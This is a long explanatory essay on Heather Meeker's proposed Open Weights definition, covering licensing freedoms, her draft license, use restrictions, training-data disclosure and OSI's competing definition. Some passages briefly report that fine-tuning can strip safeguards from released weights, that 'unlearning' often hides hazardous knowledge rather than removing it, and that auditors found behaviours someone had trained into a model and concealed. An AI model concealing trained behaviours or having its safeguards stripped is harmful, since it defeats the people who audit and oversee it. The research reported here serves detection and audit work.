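# Heather Meeker's proposal for an open weights definition for AI models

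## Why did Meeker think model weights need their own definition of openness?

Open Weights is a proposed standard for deciding when the weights of an AI model are open. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and they determine its output. Heather Meeker launched the project on June 8, 2023 with OSS Capital, a venture firm where she was then a partner. She is a lawyer who specializes in open source software licensing and wrote the handbook *Open Source for Business*.

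In *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, Meeker announced the project on her blog and asked for comments on a first draft, available on the code-sharing site GitHub. Joseph Jacks, the founder of OSS Capital, had recently posted about the issue and found a good deal of interest. Meeker wanted to publish a definition soon because developers and users had to choose between models with no agreed test of which ones were open, and she thought they were "struggling" without one. To save time, she left privacy, ethics and rights in training data to other people.

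The post names no model, but a release from a few months earlier shows the sort of confusion she had in mind. According to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*, Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 with both the weights and the code that runs them. But the license prohibited commercial reuse, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves open source software licenses, maintained that the release was not truly open source.

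Meeker also discussed the subject in a TED talk, "Why we need open-source AI." Irene Liu, who interviewed Meeker in 2026 for Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, dates the talk to 2023. According to TED's short description, Meeker explains how AI differs from conventional software and argues for developing it collaboratively. TED also describes AI companies' use of the open source label as inconsistent and confusing.

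### Source code, compiled programs and weights

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates that text into binary instructions that a processor can execute but people can hardly read. If a shop's billing program applies the wrong tax rate, someone with the source code can find the line, correct it and recompile the program, while someone with only the compiled version can do little more than run and copy it.

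The free software movement built its central test around this difference. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users of a program must have:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of modified versions.

The foundation makes access to source code a precondition for freedoms 1 and 3, but not for the other two. It defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in."

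The Open Source Initiative (OSI) applies a similar test to licenses in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). One of its ten rules requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Two others forbid discrimination against any person, group, or field of endeavor, so a license that bars business use or genetic research fails. In her launch post, Meeker singles out these two rules and Freedom Zero (the freedom to run a program for any purpose) as the parts of the tradition to preserve.

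Developers produce a model's weights by training it, rather than writing them line by line as they would an ordinary program. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, applies some simple arithmetic and sends the result to the next layer. The weights start out more or less random. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developer saves the weights in a file, which for a large model contains billions of numbers.

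In the Stanford Law School interview, Meeker said the problem was "that there's no source." A compiled program is a translation of source code that a person wrote, but she said weights are not a translation of source code. Producing and running them still takes plenty of ordinary software.

### The argument in the project's README

The fullest statement of the case is *Open Weights*, the README, or introductory file, in the project's GitHub repository. OSS Capital published the first version of this joint text, and the repository lists five contributors.

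Meeker's proposal calls it a misconception that the principles of open source licensing apply directly to neural net weights. It argues that those principles worked for software because anyone with programming skills can read source code, understand it, debug it and improve it. Nobody can look at a weight matrix and infer what the network knows. Two of the four freedoms, running and sharing, carry over to weights, but studying and modifying weights is "non-trivial, or functionally impossible." The proposal concludes that the industry needs licensing frameworks that stay close to the four freedoms but fit weights specifically.

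The software freedoms that carry over to model weights are the two that never depended on source code. These are the freedom to run a program for any purpose, known as Freedom Zero, and the freedom to redistribute copies. The Free Software Foundation had already separated them from the freedoms that require source code, and the drafters make nearly the same distinction. A license can provide both in full by granting permission, which helps explain why a project led by a licensing lawyer would put Freedom Zero at the center.

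Still, someone could accept everything the drafters say about weight matrices and decide that developers should have to release more than weights before calling a model open. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes roughly this position in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. He holds that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. On his view, the source exists and the developer is withholding it, which makes a weights-only release look a lot like a compiled program given away for free.

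The foundation's own definition of source code doesn't settle the dispute, because "the preferred form for making changes" depends on who is making them. A company that rebuilds its model from scratch changes the data and the training code, while a user who adapts a finished model starts from the weights. For that user, the README arguably understates how close weights are to source code.

### What changed in the README

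Another GitHub user's fork (a personal copy of the repository) preserves an earlier version of *Open Weights*, which gives June 2023 as its publication date. The fork has 14 commits (saved changes), compared with 29 in the current repository. The passages on source code, weight matrices and the four freedoms are identical in both.

The passage on governments is quite different. In 2023 OSS Capital wrote that governments were unlikely to produce consistent or useful standards, and that it wanted to keep them from banning AI or outlawing innovation out of fear that the technology threatened their power. The current Open-Weights text drops the remark about power and says instead that governments have failed to produce such standards "after two years of rhetoric," which probably dates the rewrite to around 2025. It is also milder about regulation. The drafters now say they don't intend the definition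 to conflict with regulation and may need to re-examine it if a consensus on regulatory standards emerges.

Meeker's launch post said the definition did not need to cover privacy, human rights or the clearance of training data "at this time." The current README says it *should not* cover them, and adds that licensing terms are a poor tool for such problems. This change may matter more than larger edits, because the exclusion began mostly as a way to save time and is now a position about what licenses are for. The revised text also has a new section on a model license and no longer mentions OSS Capital or the firm's promise to sponsor OSI's work on a definition.

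### Can people study and modify weights?

The unchanged part of the README contains a factual claim, and by late 2026 there is a fair amount of evidence about it.

Modification is the easier half to check. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples. A law firm could fine-tune a model on its own contracts until it drafts in the house style, without any of the original training data. Developers were already fine-tuning released models when the README appeared. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wants developers to release much more than weights, but even its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), by Katie Steen-James, counts fine-tuning among the advantages of open-weight models over closed ones. Steen-James objects that weights alone limit how far users can modify a model. A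 separate OSI explainer calls the fine-tuning that weights permit "superficial."

That argument is partly right. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined other developers' models that had undergone "unlearning," retraining meant to make a model forget hazardous material, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Fine-tuning can't assure a developer that something is gone, as deleting a function from source code can. But fine-tuning is still useful despite being imprecise, and modifying weights was not "functionally impossible" even in 2023.

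The README's pessimism about studying weights is harder to judge, because the evidence is new and researchers disagree about what it means. In 2023 it had good support. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two attempts from that year to interpret individual neurons, the small computing units inside a network. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

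Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and researchers took this as proof that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the exact share depends on where one sets the thresholds.

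Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, but in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

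Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any one moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai tested that on 23 open models by switching off the weaker neurons until predictions got slightly worse. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a larger number of them. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

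Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons that a person can label, while Hilton is estimating how much of the whole model anyone understands. A person could label nearly every neuron and still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer. The findings are mixed on the README's comparison with debugging. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, so nothing in the weights corresponds to the one wrong line in the billing program. Yet the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap could also help an auditor find behaviors that someone had trained in and concealed, by comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its original version, which is a kind of debugging for specialists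 rather than for "anyone with programming skills."

Much of this research depends on released weights, since outsiders could not otherwise have examined the neurons of Qwen, Llama or Gemma. Some questions require more than the weights. Steen-James points to a study of how a model memorizes and forgets, in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data of Olmo, whose developer, Ai2, had released the data and code as well as the weights.

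The README's phrase "non-trivial, or functionally impossible" combines two claims, and only the first has held up. The case for a separate standard doesn't need the second claim and is probably stronger without it. People can modify weights, so it matters a great deal whether a license lets them, whereas that permission would be worthless if modification were impossible.

Meeker's more recent account fits the evidence better than the README's does. In the Stanford Law School interview, she said openness can mean that people can see how a model works or that they have the legal right to do what they like with it. She still doubts that weights reveal much about how a model works. Models are "basically a black box once they're created," she said, but she "would not sit here and think that will always be true," since people were working on ways to unpack them. She expects the case for open models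 to grow stronger if that work succeeds, because users could then check that a model was not doing something nefarious.

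## Which rights would an open weights license have to grant?

An open weights license would have to let anyone use the weights for any purpose. This follows from the two principles Meeker wanted to preserve, Freedom Zero and the open source rules against discrimination. A developer couldn't forbid advertising or weapons research, for example, or offer its weights to everyone except its competitors.

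The launch post, the Open-Weights README and a model license show how the project would put this into practice. None has a numbered list of criteria like OSI's ten rules, and the README mentions only Freedom Zero by name. The license is the most specific. The drafters describe it as a permissive license (one that lets recipients pass on modified versions under terms they choose) that meets their definition.

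### The model license

Open-Weights' *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0* has four short clauses. The first sets the scope as neural networks, other kinds of model, software, data and anything else the licensor designates, so a developer could release the weights alone or with the code and data used to train them.

Under the second clause, the licensor lets recipients do anything that would otherwise infringe its intellectual property, including copyright, patents and trade secrets. The grant excludes trademarks and publicity rights, which are people's rights over the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. For example, a company could build a speech model's weights into its own product, but the license wouldn't let it sell that product under the developer's brand or advertise it with a famous actor's name. The grant also covers only rights the licensor holds, so recipients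 don't get permission from anyone else, such as a novelist whose book was in the training data.

The third clause lets anyone who modifies the licensed material release the new version on terms of their choice. They must still tell recipients that the licensed elements are available under the Open Weights license, by supplying a copy or a link. The last clause disclaims warranties and liability.

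The text is surprisingly unfinished for a version 1.0.0. The link in the notice clause is a placeholder, "[URL TBD]." The grant refers to "that contributor," although the text mentions no contributor earlier. The final clause protects "the license" from liability, where the drafters presumably meant the licensor.

These slips probably come from adapting an older text. In Blue Oak Council's *Blue Oak Model License 1.0.0*, a plain-language software license, "each contributor" lets users do everything that would otherwise infringe "that contributor's copyright." The Open Weights drafters seem to have changed the start of the sentence to "the licensor" and left the rest unchanged. The two licenses' disclaimers of liability are also nearly identical. SPDX's entry in its standard catalogue of licenses, *Blue Oak Model License 1.0.0* (2019), dates the license to March 2019, four years before Meeker's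 project. Blue Oak Council lists Meeker as a director.

The Open Weights license borrows wording from the Blue Oak license, which OSI approved in January 2024, according to Open Source Initiative's *Blue Oak Model License*. But the drafters left out two useful provisions. One prevents contributors from revoking the license, and the other gives anyone who breaks its notice rule 30 days after a written warning to comply. A company about to build a product on a model would want to know that the developer couldn't withdraw permission two years later, and the Open Weights license has no term that guarantees this.

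### Does anyone own the weights?

A copyright license permits something that the law would otherwise forbid, but it isn't clear that copyright law restricts weights at all. Copyright requires human authorship, and Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights may not have enough of it. Developers select the data, but the training process determines the values. Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison with a compiled program, because programmers wrote its source code by hand. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also treats copyright in weights as unlikely, while acknowledging that there is no settled precedent.

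The Open Weights grant works whether or not copyright protects weights. Suppose a startup copies a licensed model and sells a service built on it. If a court decides that copyright protects the weights, the startup already has permission, and if not, it never needed a copyright owner's permission. Because the grant covers intellectual property "without limitation," it would probably extend to more unusual rights too. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), for instance, argues that weights could qualify for a *sui generis* right, a form of protection separate from ordinary copyright.

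A license's restrictions are harder to enforce if there is no copyright in the weights. The developer can't sue for copyright infringement when a user breaks a rule, and may have to rely on contract law. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) is meant to create a contract by treating anyone who uses or distributes the model as having agreed to the terms. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and Meta might struggle to show that someone who got a copy from a third party had agreed to the terms.

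The same problem affects the one duty in the Open Weights license. Users have to give notice only when passing on the weights "requires the license," so if no intellectual property right covers the weights, the duty doesn't apply. Losing that duty matters little, but uncertainty about whether such a right exists does far more damage to a license meant mainly to restrict what people do.

### Why there is no copyleft version

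The Open-Weights drafters have no plans for a copyleft license, which would require people to share modified versions under the same terms. They say only that such licenses "cannot translate well" to weights, but at least two good reasons support that claim.

Copyleft depends on copyright. In a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, Richard Fontana described how the GPL, the best-known copyleft license, uses copyright law to keep software free. Someone who distributes a modified GPL program and withholds the source code loses permission under the license and infringes copyright. If a court ruled that copyright doesn't cover weights, a developer could not use the threat of an infringement claim to enforce copyleft on them. A permissive license would still work after such a ruling because it imposes almost no conditions.

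It is also unclear what copyleft would require people to share. Yuskeselieva, in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, points out that terms such as "source code" and "derivative work" assume material that humans can read. According to *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024), strong copyleft would arguably extend to the model, the training code and any new data. A law firm that fine-tuned such a model on its clients' contracts and then distributed the result might have to publish the contracts, which it has no right to do. Weak copyleft requires people to share only what they modified, but that could still include data.

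Without copyleft, a company can take an Open Weights model, improve it and sell the improved version under a closed license. Everyone else keeps the original weights but has no claim on the improvements.

### Three licenses

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT License, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). This permissive license lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the licensed material, as long as copies carry the copyright notice and license text. It satisfies both of Meeker's principles.

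The MIT License, though, covers "software," so a lawyer could question whether it applies to a file of weights, and it never mentions patents. The Open Weights license deals with both points but otherwise adds little for the user. Meeker seems comfortable with software licenses for models. In the Stanford Law School interview, she said there were open-weight models "under open source licenses" that were starting to rival those of the big providers.

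Developers can't easily attach a usage policy to a standard license of this kind. Apache 2.0, another permissive license, grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* concludes that this leaves no legal room for limits on use, and that the license often overrides a policy meant to add them.

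Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, about six weeks after Meeker launched her project. Its license allows modification and most commercial use free of charge, but it fails both principles. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse at its discretion. A startup that passes that threshold later does not need permission. In practice the clause excludes a handful of companies that were already very large, and it seems clearly aimed at Meta's rivals.

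The license also forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A startup that trained its own model on practice questions written by Llama 2 would be in breach. An acceptable use policy prohibits some other uses. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the model. Meta's later Llama 3.1 license still requires very large platforms to ask permission, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) records.

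OpenRAIL-M is a harder case, because most people would approve of its restrictions. It is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which attach a list of forbidden uses to an AI release but otherwise leave commercial use free. *AI weights are not open "source"* (Sijbrandij, 2023) lists among the forbidden uses breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, and generating verifiably false information in order to harm others. The version from BigScience, a research collaboration, also forbids defaming or harassing people.

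A license with a list of prohibited uses, however reasonable, doesn't permit use for every purpose, so OpenRAIL-M fails Freedom Zero. Sijbrandij, who wrote with Meeker's input, wanted people to call such licenses "ethical" instead of "open." That seems fair to both sides, since users learn that there are rules to check and the label doesn't imply that the developer was wrong to set them.

### The dispute over use restrictions

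McDuff and colleagues present RAIL's clauses as an option for developers who want to publish their work but worry about malicious or negligent uses. RAIL's supporters don't argue that every model needs them. A researcher who would otherwise have kept a model private might release it on those terms, and the restrictions would then lead to more sharing. Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked at the RAIL Initiative and Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, describes the licenses in *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023) as "social vehicles toward decentralized control of AI."

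Software licenses with ethical restrictions have had "relatively limited" adoption, according to The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'*, but Sonar, a software company, finds that AI practitioners are asking for restrictions. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which nearly 650,000 had a license. About 12% of the licenses contained behavioral restrictions, and 61.5% were ordinary open source licenses. The researchers describe adoption of behavioral restrictions as growing, but an earlier study by some of them put the share above 20%. If the two studies counted in the same way, the share may not have grown even if the number of restricted models has.

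Some developers have changed their minds about restricting use. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but not of R1, which followed it. The image generator Stable Diffusion started with a restricted license, moved to an open source one and then returned to a restricted one. McDuff and colleagues say such changes happen partly because no court has tested the restrictions.

Meeker objected to making rules about how people use AI part of the definition of openness, but not to the rules themselves. In her launch post, she encouraged others to write standards for ethical licensing and to take part in the legislative process. Henderson and Lemley go further and want statutes to distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones, because developers' private terms can discourage good-faith research, limit competition and create something close to copyright where none should exist. They admit that their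 approach would leave developers with even fewer ways to prevent misuse.

In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation's licensing manager called RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical, according to the technology news site Slashdot. The foundation complained that these licenses don't require what users need to control their own computing, including the complete training inputs and the source code for training. The Open Weights license doesn't require those things either, so the same complaint applies to it. The foundation also recommends strong copyleft for programs. It agrees with Meeker about use restrictions, but probably not about releasing only the weights.

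An older essay, the GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, makes a more practical argument. It gives the example of a programmer who hates spinach and licenses a program for processing any vegetable except spinach. If many programmers added restrictions like this, users would have to check many licenses before every task. Something similar could happen with AI. McDuff and colleagues ran an online tool that let developers add up to 15 optional restrictions to 10 mandatory ones, and people used it to create more than 300 licenses in 14 months. The wording of the major licenses overlaps a good deal, which should reduce the confusion, but a product built on several models could still inherit several lists of restrictions.

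There is little evidence that the restrictions prevent harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the license prohibited military use. A developer can't see what someone does with a model on a private computer. McDuff and colleagues, who support the clauses, say tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking."

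Lawyers disagree about whether the wording of RAIL restrictions would hold up in court. Kate Downing argued that some were probably too vague to enforce. In *Vague No Ops* (2023), Mitchell, the executive director of Blue Oak Council, questioned why commentators kept raising that possibility when even Downing went on to assume the restrictions were enforceable. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Mitchell also wondered how far the drafters meant to pursue unethical users and how far they were just expressing concern.

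Use restrictions can still influence people who want to follow the rules. A bank's legal department will probably read and obey the license, but a scammer won't. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* credits the licenses with supporting public-interest aims, but identifies weak enforcement against downstream users as their main limitation. This helps explain why the group behind that assessment put its "do no harm" requirement in other criteria instead of the license. Meeker's project had made much the same choice.

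### Risk and government control

If licenses do little to stop misuse, governments might restrict open models directly, which Meeker opposes. In the Stanford Law School interview, she said she didn't think open models were "inherently riskier" than closed ones. She noted that even the people building the most advanced models don't always know what those models are doing, and that open source software had often been blamed for problems unrelated to its being open. She said the danger lay in the "uncontrolled nature" of open models and that society would have to make a decision about that.

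Özcan and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall weights after releasing them, and that users can remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model. A developer who grants an Open Weights license agrees to give up that control, because the license lets everyone copy and alter the model as they like. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

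Meeker accepted that there was no single answer to whether a central authority should control AI, but she leaned toward no. She thought detailed government control would hamper the technology and risk surveillance. She preferred that governments require openness in the models they use, rather than try to regulate all models. She argued that taxpayers pay for those systems, and that government decisions affect everyone's lives and should respect due process.

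This proposal is more modest than regulating the whole industry, but it may need more than open weights. Suppose a benefits agency used an AI model to help decide claims. With Open Weights, the agency could run the model on its own computers and let outside experts test it. But a claimant who wanted to know why the agency had rejected her would still learn little from the weights, since Meeker calls models a black box. She would probably need to know something about how the developer had trained the model, which the Open Weights license doesn't oblige the developer to disclose.

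## What would a developer have to disclose about training data and code?

Neither the project's README nor its model license requires a developer to disclose anything about training data or training code. In the launch post, Meeker wrote that a definition had to settle what a licensor must disclose, as well as what the license must allow, and she expected this to be "the most difficult challenge" in writing one.

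Suppose a company trains a model on ten thousand novels. The disclosure question is whether it must publish the novels, or at least a list of them, before it can call the weights open. Any definition of openness settles this question, because a definition that requires only the weights lets the company keep its training data private. Meeker's definition doesn't cover the separate question of whether the company had the right to use the novels, which may have required the novelists' permission.

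A company that publishes a list of the novels in its training data gives the novelists evidence for a lawsuit, so doubts about its right to use the novels discourage disclosure.

A developer could apply the Open-Weights license to only a file of weights, without even the inference code (the software that loads and runs a model), and the license would work as intended. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) similarly says that Meeker's 2023 definition clarifies how people may use and distribute the final parameters, while the process behind the model stays undisclosed. OSI promotes a competing definition, but the license supports this description.

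### Meeker's view in 2026

In the Stanford Law School interview, Meeker divided a model into training software, weights and data. She called the software "the easy part," because developers build almost all AI with open source tools that anyone can get. She said data was "really the sticking point," as people who try to define open source AI disagree about whether developers must provide the data or only describe it. She thought providing all of it was "probably functionally impossible" for most of the models anyone cares about.

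She still saw value in knowing how a developer had trained a model. If people could examine the training method and see that it was biased, she said, they could judge whether the model was any good. She didn't say whether a definition should require developers to disclose the training method.

Meeker is right that the general tools are free. But a developer also writes code to choose and filter documents, and picks the settings for the training run. Outsiders have none of this unless the developer publishes it, and many don't. Benhamou and Reymond (2025), in *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, count DeepSeek among the developers whose releases lack training data and training code. Privacy law and other people's copyrights rarely prevent a developer from disclosing training code.

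### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

OSI published its own answer in October 2024. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), the Open Source Initiative requires developers to release three things:

- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, and where others can get any data that is public or for sale.
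- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, on terms OSI approves.

OSI's definition applies these requirements even when a developer releases only part of a system. A developer who calls weights open source must also supply the data information and the code that produced them, so a weights-only release can't qualify under any license. Meeker's project could reply that it uses a different name, Open Weights, but its README also advertises "open source compatible licensing" for weights, and in OSI's view a license alone can't make weights open source.

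It is less clear whether a developer must ever hand over data. The definition itself mentions only information about data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says developers must also share any training data they can legally reshare. They must say where to get data that is public or on sale. They must describe data they can't share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, gave this stricter account when he replied to Schneier, who had accused OSI of allowing secret training data. A developer who read only the definition could reasonably conclude that a description was enough.

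Benhamou and Reymond, legal scholars at the University of Geneva, call the duty to describe training data "rather expansive" and note that it has no exception for trade secrets. They also consider it stricter than the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

### An example: weights without the training data

Suppose a developer releases a language model's weights and inference code under the MIT License but does not release the training data or training code. A hospital wants to use the model to summarize discharge notes.

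Under the MIT License, the hospital can run the model on its own servers, so patient records never leave the building. The license also lets the hospital fine-tune the model on past notes until the summaries follow its usual format, and then give or sell that version to other hospitals.

Then the staff notice that the summaries are worse for children. They can measure the problem and probably reduce it by fine-tuning on more pediatric notes, but they can't find out whether the original data contained few pediatric records or whether a filter removed them. They also can't check whether the model did well on a medical exam because the questions were in its training data.

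The hospital would also struggle to make the model forget an outdated treatment. A LessWrong post, *open weights open source*, describes a company that wants a model to know nothing about its competitors. The most reliable method is to delete every reference to them from the training data and retrain, which the company can't do without the data. Sam (2024) compares Meta's Llama with a model trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in the OSI forum thread *Open Weights or Open Source AI?*. With the archive, a user could find and filter out sexually explicit pages, then retrain the model.

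| | The example | Open Weights README and license | OSAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use, modify and share for any purpose | Yes | Required | Required |
| Weights | Yes | Required | Required |
| Inference code | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Training code | No | Not required | Required |
| Detailed information about training data | No | Not required | Required |

The release satisfies both of Meeker's principles but fails the OSAID on training code and data information. Mixtral, whose weights the French company Mistral released under Apache 2.0, also failed when volunteers for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) tested the definition on existing models. While the definition was still a draft, OSI wrote in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that Mistral's models would fail under any license because the company didn't share data information.

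### Is training data the real source code?

If training data is a neural network's source code, as Schneier argues, both standards are too weak. A participant in an OSI forum thread, *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, similarly compared weights to a compiled program, and the data and code together to source code. The participant argued that nobody would call a software project open source if it kept two of its libraries proprietary, even if it documented them very well. That is a good argument against accepting a description in place of the data.

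Other participants focused on what users lose. One asked in *Welcome diverse approaches to training data* whether open source grants the freedom to study and modify a system, or "just the freedom to fine tune." Another, in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, thought disclosing data and code mattered more than how a developer licensed the weights, which they called "a single derivative component." This conflicts with Meeker's approach, which starts from the license.

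OSI replies that nobody programs a model in the ordinary sense. Developers can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source code, but even a model's creators have trouble getting the same result when they repeat a training run. Meeker made the same point in the Stanford interview. This difficulty makes the comparison with a compiler imperfect, but perhaps not wrong. The hospital needs only a similar model trained on better data, not an exact copy, and OSI itself assumes in its standard of a "substantially equivalent" system that a skilled person could build one.

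One reader of Schneier's blog raised a more practical objection, asking how useful open source is "if you can't run the compiler," given how much computing power it takes to train a large model. Most hospitals couldn't retrain one even with all the data, but a university or a rival company might, and people can learn from the data without retraining anything. Another reader replied that the option to rebuild a system keeps everyone "honest," even though most users will only want the finished weights.

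Privacy law gives developers a good reason to withhold data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on its patients' records but not to publish them. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, so there is no central dataset to release. If a definition required developers to release all their training data, no model trained in these ways could qualify.

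Copyright causes trouble even for developers who want to publish everything. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, an open dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. According to OSI, sharing the Pile appears to be legal in Japan, but its status in the European Union is unclear. If openness depended on sharing the dataset, Pythia might be open source in Japan but not elsewhere, or might stop being open source after people had built products on it. OSI also suspects that closed developers have trained on similar material, but this is hard to prove, so developers who publish their data take a legal risk that secretive competitors avoid.

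One participant in the thread that Sam started suggested that developers could publish the address of each public web page they used, with the date and a digital fingerprint of its contents, and let others download the pages themselves. This would avoid redistributing copyrighted text, but pages change and disappear, so the list would become less useful each year.

OSI also relies on its consultation, in which volunteers rated training code and data-processing code as more important for modifying a system than the data. Sam disputes the result, saying that negative votes decided it, including some from a Meta lawyer in the group examining Llama. Without the negative votes, he says, the same method would have made training data a requirement. Another participant thought someone should check whether the voting had been fair. Maffulli says Meta vehemently opposes OSI's definition.

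Privacy and copyright are good reasons not to require every developer to publish all its training data, but they are much weaker reasons for saying nothing about the data, and they hardly apply to training code. The hospital in the example could have learned a good deal from a description of the medical records and the filters, without seeing any patient's file. Schneier himself suggested calling partly open models "open weights," apparently without knowing that Meeker had proposed the term the year before.

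### Are any models fully open?

In the Stanford interview, Meeker said she didn't really know of any model she would call fully open source, because the data is difficult to provide. Supporters of OSI's compromise had made a similar claim. When the OSAID came out, one of them warned against insisting on a standard that "will not actually be met by any model builder" (BigDATAwire, 2024).

At least one developer had already come close to this level of disclosure. According to Axios's *"Open" software needs an AI rethink* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, released a model in February 2024 with its weights, full training data and pre-training code. The model, the first OLMo, later passed OSI's test of its Open Source AI Definition, as did Pythia and three others.

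Ai2 has continued to release models this way. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, came with full training data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), according to *Olmo 3*, a post by a team member in the newsletter Interconnects. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts the dataset, Dolma 3, at six trillion tokens. InfoQ (2025) reports that the models, datasets and other training material all have permissive licenses. On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five more models that the institute calls fully open.

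So Meeker's remark is wrong if "fully open" means that the developer has released the weights, data and code. She may have had a stricter test in mind, in which users must also have permission to use all the writing in the training data. OSI thinks the original Dolma dataset, which Ai2 used for the first OLMo models, has the same legal uncertainties as the Pile. Ai2 can license its own work in assembling a dataset, but it can't give permission on behalf of everyone whose writing is in it. There may be no large language model that passes this stricter test, though the distinction would matter little to an ordinary developer.

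Her narrower claim, about *most* of the models people care about, is better supported. The main Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which Interconnects concedes isn't huge, and the Olmicro models have at most 2.7 billion. When Olmo 3 appeared, The Decoder noted that the best open-weight reasoning models came mostly from China, and that most supposedly open source models included only the weights. But size alone doesn't make disclosure impossible. A participant in Sam's thread reported that Japan's National Institute of Informatics had released models of up to 172 billion parameters and published all the datasets. The institute hadn't called the models open source, and the participant guessed that it feared losing the label if part of a dataset became unavailable.

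The Olmo releases also support Meeker's view that it helps to know how a developer trained a model. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's data from preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual examples and tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements. A month earlier, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reported that researchers had traced a model's social reasoning to its training data and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence. Neither team could have looked up the examples responsible with only the weights.

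## Who adopted the idea, and who defined openness differently?

Within three weeks of Meeker's launch, Sid Sijbrandij had used her term in a scheme for classifying AI licenses. A few other people responded to the proposal directly, mostly with doubts. Later work by the Open Source Alliance, the Linux Foundation and the G7 resembles parts of Meeker's proposal, but there is no sign that the drafters drew on it. "Open weights" has become a common term, though people often use it more loosely than Meeker did.

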